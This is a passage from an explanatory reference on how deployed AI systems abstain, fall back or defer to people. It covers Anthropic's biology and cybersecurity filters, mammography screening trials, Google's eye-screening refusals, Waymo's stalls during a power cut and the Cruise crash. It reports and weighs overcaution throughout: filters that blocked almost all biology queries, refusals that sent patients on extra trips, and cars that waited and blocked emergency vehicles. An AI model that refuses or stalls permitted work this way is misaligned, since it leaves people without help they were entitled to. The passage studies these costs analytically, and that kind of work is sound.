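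According to Anthropic, the filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure includes people who never asked about biology or security, so it is a poor measure of how often the filters triggered for those who did. If 2 percent of sessions concerned biology and every one of them triggered a fallback, the average could still be below 5 percent. Biologists experienced something close to this at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company intentionally released the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion (an infectious protein) is without switching to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

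Anthropic accepted the false alarms because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the filters improved. A fallback also does little harm, since the user still gets an answer. Suppose a fallback does 0.1 units of harm to a harmless user, and helping a dangerous one does 1,000,000. The filter should then trigger whenever the chance of danger is above one in 10 million. Confirming with 95 percent confidence that a type of request is safer than that would mean checking about 30 million examples and finding no dangerous ones. Nobody can calibrate a filter that finely, so it makes sense to block whole topics at first.

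Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its filters to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls this extra caution a "safety margin" and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The Gemini researchers mentioned earlier made the opposite choice and gave the most weight to false alarms on plainly harmless requests.

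Anthropic has adjusted the filters several times:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch of Fable 5 | Almost all biology requests go to a weaker model |
| June 30 | New cybersecurity filter | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging |
| August 7 | Retrained biology filter | About 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests |
| November 9 | Launch of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Strong filters stay on Fable, and more organizations can apply for Mythos |

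For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the filter should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the filter. The result gives a rough estimate of the earlier false alarms. If people's questions stayed the same and the new filter added few new alarms, about 85% of biology fallbacks at launch were on requests that Anthropic is now willing to let Fable 5 answer. Anthropic is less precise about harmful requests the filter misses. It says it verified that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm.

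Requests of that last kind, in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design, still go to a weaker model, so Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research. A better filter may not solve this. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. The same question about venom could come from a chemist or a poisoner, and the text alone may not reveal which. More information about the person asking could help tell them apart. Anthropic now considers "account trust signals" when deciding whether to block requests to two other models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to an Anthropic help page. It also has verification programs that let organizations apply for Claude Mythos, the version of the Fable model for cybersecurity and biomedical work. Anthropic had recently expanded these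 programs when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Who pays for a fallback

The burden falls mostly on people with legitimate work in the restricted fields. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, warns that even routine cybersecurity tasks will have high fallback rates. The filters also check files, web search results and anything else the model reads, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so one false alarm can affect several later questions.

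Some users also pay money for false alarms. Anthropic charges for a request even when one of its filters for biology, copying or some kinds of AI development stops it before the model produces any output. Anthropic says that it charges to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these filters have the lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for requests that the cybersecurity filter stops before any output. Anthropic must be estimating its filters' false-alarm rates to rank them this way, but the help page doesn't state them.

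The filters also make independent testing harder. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* argues that a score for Fable 5 without its filters would describe a model that the public can't use. A score with the filters could soon be out of date, because Anthropic can adjust them at any time. Testers should therefore report the share of questions that went to the weaker model and the date of the test.

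In late November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models, an option it had rejected for Fable 5. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and on how they test them. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. A pause amounts to abstaining on every request to the new model. The burden then falls on everyone who would have used it, rather than mainly on biologists and security workers, and includes people whose questions no filter would have stopped.

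### Measuring harm that did not happen

Developers can count fallbacks, appeals and failed searches much more easily than they can count the insults, injuries or attacks that a cautious system prevented. Counting what was prevented is harder still when no one can check what the system would have got wrong.

Google has the easiest task. It could test the blocked gorilla label on photographs whose owners had agreed to take part, hiding the results from users so that nobody saw an offensive label on their own photographs. Reviewers could then count how often the system applied the label to a person. They could usually identify these errors by looking at the photograph. The main difficulty is that people could not check enough photographs by hand to detect an error rate of one in a billion.

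For age prediction, a test on people of known age would measure how many teenagers the system places under restrictions, but not how much harm the restrictions prevent. Researchers could in principle have compared how teenagers fared in countries where ChatGPT had age prediction and in the European Union, where it had not yet launched. That comparison would give only partial evidence, because a few weeks is too short to reveal a change in rare harms and the regions differ in other ways. Randomly assigning the restrictions would give clearer evidence, but it would deliberately leave some teenagers without them.

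Misuse filters are the hardest to assess. The expected harm that a filter avoids is roughly

number of dangerous requests × share that the filter catches × reduction in the chance of success × damage from a success

The reduction is the difference between an attacker's chance of success with the strong model and with the weaker one. Tests can help estimate the middle two terms. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of simulated cyberattack tasks with its filters on, and it can run the same tasks on the weaker model for comparison. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to find false alarms, so reviewers could estimate how many of the stopped requests were dangerous. But test tasks differ from real attacks, and reviewers may not be able to tell what a person intended or would have managed to do.

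A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that a filter works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe without the filter is 5 percent each year. Even if the filter did nothing, 95 percent of years would pass without one. It would take 59 years in a row without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the risk had fallen below 5 percent, and by then both the model and the filter would be long out of date.

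A developer can instead work out how much harm a filter would have to prevent to justify its cost. Suppose the filter causes 10 million unnecessary fallbacks a year, each costing the user $1 in lost time or quality, and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion. The filter is then worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Experts may disagree about whether it does, but they can argue about a specific number. If the developer cuts unnecessary fallbacks by 85 percent and the filter still catches as many dangerous requests, the threshold falls to 0.015 points. Reducing false alarms strengthens the case for a filter even when nobody can measure the harm the filter prevents.

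## Deployed systems that pass doubtful cases to people

When a filter sends a request to a weaker model, nobody has to read it. If a doubtful case goes to a doctor or a remote operator, the abstention cost depends partly on how many other cases are waiting. The best evidence that passing doubtful cases to people can work comes from breast cancer screening.

### One radiologist or two

In the Swedish screening program, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read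 those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
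| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarized in the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. That analysis also found that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2 percent, which by this reference's calculation means that about 12 percent of examinations had two readers. This design can save at most 50 percent, because at least one radiologist reads every examination.

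Cancers diagnosed between screenings are the more important measure, since they include the ones that screening missed. They were 12 percent less common with AI support, but this could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, and they succeeded.

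The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent is statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to patients. Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings, or about one fewer for every seven extra cancers found. Some of the other six might have been found at the next screening, in which case earlier treatment may have helped. Others might never have caused symptoms. The AI both chose the number of readers and helped them spot suspicious areas, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

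Other trials have divided the work differently. When AI replaced one of two radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, screening found at least as many cancers, and AI alone did about as well as two radiologists. In the AI-STREAM trial in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each examination, AI support raised detection by 13.8 percent. The review calculates an average effect across the three trials but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

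### Why this is not quite abstention

Unlike an abstaining classifier, the software in the Swedish trial did not clear anyone by itself. A score of 10 meant high risk, not uncertainty, and examinations with middling scores got no extra reader.

Sending cases to people by risk makes sense when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A second reading is worth its cost if

chance of cancer × chance that only the second reader finds it × cost of a missed cancer

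is more than the cost of the reading. Suppose the second radiologist finds 10 percent of cancers that the first would have missed, counted as a share of all cancers. If 5 percent of the women in a group have cancer, the second radiologist prevents one miss for every 200 examinations. If 0.05 percent have it, preventing one miss takes 20,000 examinations. These figures are this reference's own, like those in the other worked examples below.

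Data from Norway give an idea of how many cancers could be missed as a result of the saving. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* scored past examinations, including 949 with cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 305 from women whose cancers appeared later. The software gave the top score to 92.7 percent of the first group but to only 40 percent of the second. Screening with two radiologists had not caught the later cancers, so a second reader would probably not have helped much with those the software scored lower.

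The danger is in missing some of the 69 cancers that radiologists found despite a lower score. For 21 of them, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the examination. A single radiologist reading those examinations would probably have missed about half of the 21, or 1 percent of all the cancers found at screening. The software's help in reading the images might make up for that loss, as the Swedish results suggest it did overall.

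A software update can change whose exam gets a second reader. In the comparison of Transpara versions, the version used in Sweden gave the top score of 10 to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5 percent. That should make it safer to have only one person read the exams with lower scores. But neither version gave a 10 to more than about 45 percent of the cancers that appeared between screenings.

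### Choosing whoever is more likely to be right

CoDoC, introduced in 2023, is closer to the deferral methods described earlier. It uses a diagnostic model's confidence score to choose between the model and a doctor, based on which did better on past cases with similar scores.

The gain from combining people and models can be large when they fail on different cases. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at recognizing early scarring. A system that combined them reduced the number of cases radiologists had to assess by 73.7 to 92 percent.

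CoDoC's developers tested it on past data, using answers that doctors had recorded while working through an ordinary mix of cases. A radiologist who receives only the hard cases may need longer for each or tire sooner, and the old records can't show whether accuracy would suffer.

A reviewer's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how much reviewing will help. Suppose a model passes 100 hard cases to a reviewer and would have misclassified 40 of them. The reviewer is right 95 percent of the time overall but only 65 percent of the time on these cases. A developer who uses the overall figure expects the reviewer to make 5 mistakes, 35 fewer than the model would have made. The reviewer actually makes 35, only 5 fewer than the model. Before relying on a reviewer, a developer should measure that person's accuracy on the cases the model would pass on.

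### Photographs that the system refused

When Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected a photograph, it could not provide anyone to examine the patient. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The system rejected images below a minimum quality, which its developers had set to keep its answers accurate. According to MIT Technology Review's report on the study, nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

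Patients whose photographs the system rejected were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some lost time retaking or editing pictures. Before the system arrived, nurses emailed photographs to a specialist, who typically replied within one to two weeks. Doing the same with some of the rejected photographs may have been better than sending those patients to another clinic.

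Refusals can do more harm than wrong answers. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 80 of whom have disease that threatens their sight. The system refuses to grade the photographs of 210 patients and detects 95 percent of the cases among the rest. If the disease is equally common among the refused patients, and half of those who have it never make the second trip that a refusal requires, about eight people miss treatment because of refusals and about three because of wrong answers. An accuracy figure that leaves out refused photographs would include only the three.

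*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a later study in Thailand of 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. Specialists checked every image as a safety measure. The system was 94.7 percent accurate for sight-threatening disease. The clinics referred 31.5 percent of patients because of disease, poor eyesight or an image the system could not grade. A program with that referral rate needs specialists with time to see those patients, however accurate its classifier is.

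### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless cars show that asking a person for help can work on ordinary days but fail when many cars ask at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment.

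In a filing to its California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual number and replies slowed. The cars wait until somebody answers, so some stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The filing shows that some cars must have stopped more than once, so accounts of more than 1,500 stalled cars confused stops with cars. Waymo says the stops were not all at dark lights, since ordinary congestion could also cause them. In over 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

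The others had to wait for someone to come and move them. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Waymo also had a hotline for emergency workers who needed a car moved, but it failed at the same time. City staff called it 31 times, The Voice of San Francisco reports, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline, so the hotline added little as a backup. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to put emergency workers through to a person within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

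Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Outsiders can't tell whether that is enough on a normal day, let alone in an emergency. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a Senate investigation of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

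San Francisco officials objected that some of Waymo's staff are in the Philippines. The Senate report found that messages take 250 milliseconds to reach overseas staff and 150 to reach those in the United States. For a stationary car, an extra tenth of a second matters far less than several minutes in a queue. Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, blamed operational management rather than software.

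### How a queue changes the cost of asking

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road, and each has a 2 percent chance of needing help in any minute. If the cars need help independently, about 20 requests arrive each minute, and more than 40 arrive in fewer than one minute in 10,000. Twenty employees who take 30 seconds per request can answer 40 a minute, so a car almost never waits for a free employee.

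During a power cut, all the cars have the same reason to request help. The table shows what happens if the higher rate of requests lasts for half an hour. The last column assumes that a mistake is as bad as 1,000 minutes of waiting and that the employees never make mistakes.

| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Time until a new request has an answer | A car should ask if its chance of a mistake is above |
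|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.5 minutes | 1 in 2,000 |
| 44 | 120 | 3.5 minutes | 1 in 286 |
| 50 | 300 | 8 minutes | 1 in 125 |
| 60 | 600 | 15.5 minutes | 1 in 65 |

The queue is very sensitive to the number of requests once the staff are fully occupied. Increasing requests by about a third, from 44 to 60 a minute, makes the queue five times as long. Even if requests then fell back to 20 a minute, the staff would need half an hour to clear the 600 waiting cars.

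A fixed threshold for asking is therefore wrong during a surge. At 50 requests a minute, a car with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake should go, but under the normal threshold it stops and makes the queue longer. Waiting also delays other people. If each stopped car holds up nine others, the total delay is ten times as long, and the threshold rises from 1 in 125 to 1 in 12.5.

A company could avoid the problem by hiring enough people for the worst day, but handling 60 requests a minute takes 30 employees, and on a normal day 20 of them would have no requests to answer. It could instead train other staff to help in an emergency, or take cars off the road as soon as requests begin to surge.

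Waymo's own changes reduce the number of requests. It now gets an automatic alert when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as having a blackout. Cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, a Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In effect, Waymo raises the threshold for requesting help when many cars would otherwise request it at once.

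Whether the change is safe depends on how well the cars handle dark traffic lights without remote help. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark lights during the outage, and KQED reports that Waymo described these crossings as free of incidents. If none of 7,000 crossings led to a crash, we can be 95 percent confident that the crash rate is below one in 2,300 crossings. But remote staff may have approved many of those crossings, so the rate could be higher when the cars decide alone.

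### When the reviewer is wrong

A quick answer can also be wrong. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, according to the preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). The employee was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain the mistake.

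The car had done the right thing until it got the answer. Waymo told Markey's office that its driving system can reject suggestions from remote staff, but it did not reject this one. A safer system would treat a person's answer as evidence and combine it with what the car's sensors show. Suppose that the car puts the chance of an active school bus at 90 percent, and that employees answer such questions wrongly 5 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance is still about 32 percent:

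0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

With a child's life at risk, the car should stay where it is and ask somebody else. If the car had initially put the chance at only 10 percent, a "No" would reduce it to about 0.6 percent.

Reviewers can also trust the machine too much. According to the liver study, seeing an AI's result can bias radiologists without their noticing, though senior radiologists may favor their own judgment. One way to prevent this is to hide the result until the radiologist has decided. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, ScreenTrustCAD did this when it tested AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists.

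In the Swedish trial, radiologists did use the AI's output, and the results are fairly reassuring. If low scores had made the single readers careless, more cancers should have appeared between screenings, but the trial makes a rise of more than 18 percent unlikely. The radiologists also don't seem to have accepted every warning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, 1.5 percent in each group had a false alarm.

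Overreliance can still be hard to see in an average, because it does harm only when the machine is wrong. Suppose that software misses 10 of 100 cancers. A radiologist who reads the images independently finds 7 of those 10, while one who reads less carefully after seeing a low score finds only 2. The second radiologist catches less than a third as many of the software's misses, but the share of all cancers found falls only from 97 to 92 percent. A small study could easily fail to detect that difference.

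Radiologists can easily become less attentive when screening. Those in Germany's program interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Managers could check for overreliance by adding past examinations that the software scored wrongly to the radiologists' usual work. A radiologist who misses far more of these with the score visible than without it is relying on the software too much.

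### A fallback that was not safe

Waymo's cars blocked streets because they waited for an answer, but two years earlier a car from Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, severely injured a pedestrian because it didn't wait. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from two outside reports that Cruise had commissioned.

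| Seconds after the car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with the woman underneath |
| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The car pulled over, which was supposed to be the safe choice. Engineers call the resulting stop a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal. The car might have gone on for up to 100 feet, but it stopped early because the software detected a slipping wheel. The software did not detect that somebody was trapped.

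The fallback depended on a classifier. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the collision software decided whether to pull over or stay put based on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. After a side impact, the car would often pull over. The software therefore had to classify the collision correctly to choose a safe response, at a moment when the car's sensors could not detect the woman properly. Cruise adds that a mapping error contributed, because the car did not identify its lane as the outermost one.

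Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff, who were connected within five seconds. If moving with a person underneath is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, a one-minute wait is worthwhile whenever the chance that somebody is trapped is above one in 100,000. The chance was far higher than that, because the software had already braked for an object it treated as a possible person. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen to clear the road quickly because people had criticized it when its cars blocked traffic in earlier incidents.

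Cars with remote help still need a safe fallback because the connection can fail. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. The Senate report objects that this assumes a car can get off the road safely without the help it requested. Staying in place can also be unsafe, for example on a fast road, so a car needs a way to tell these situations apart even when it has misclassified others.

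Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said that an update would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated that the original software would cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week would take between 2 and 19 years to have one such collision. Waymo's cars now drive over 4 million miles a week, and at that rate the same fault would cause one every 2.5 to 25 weeks.
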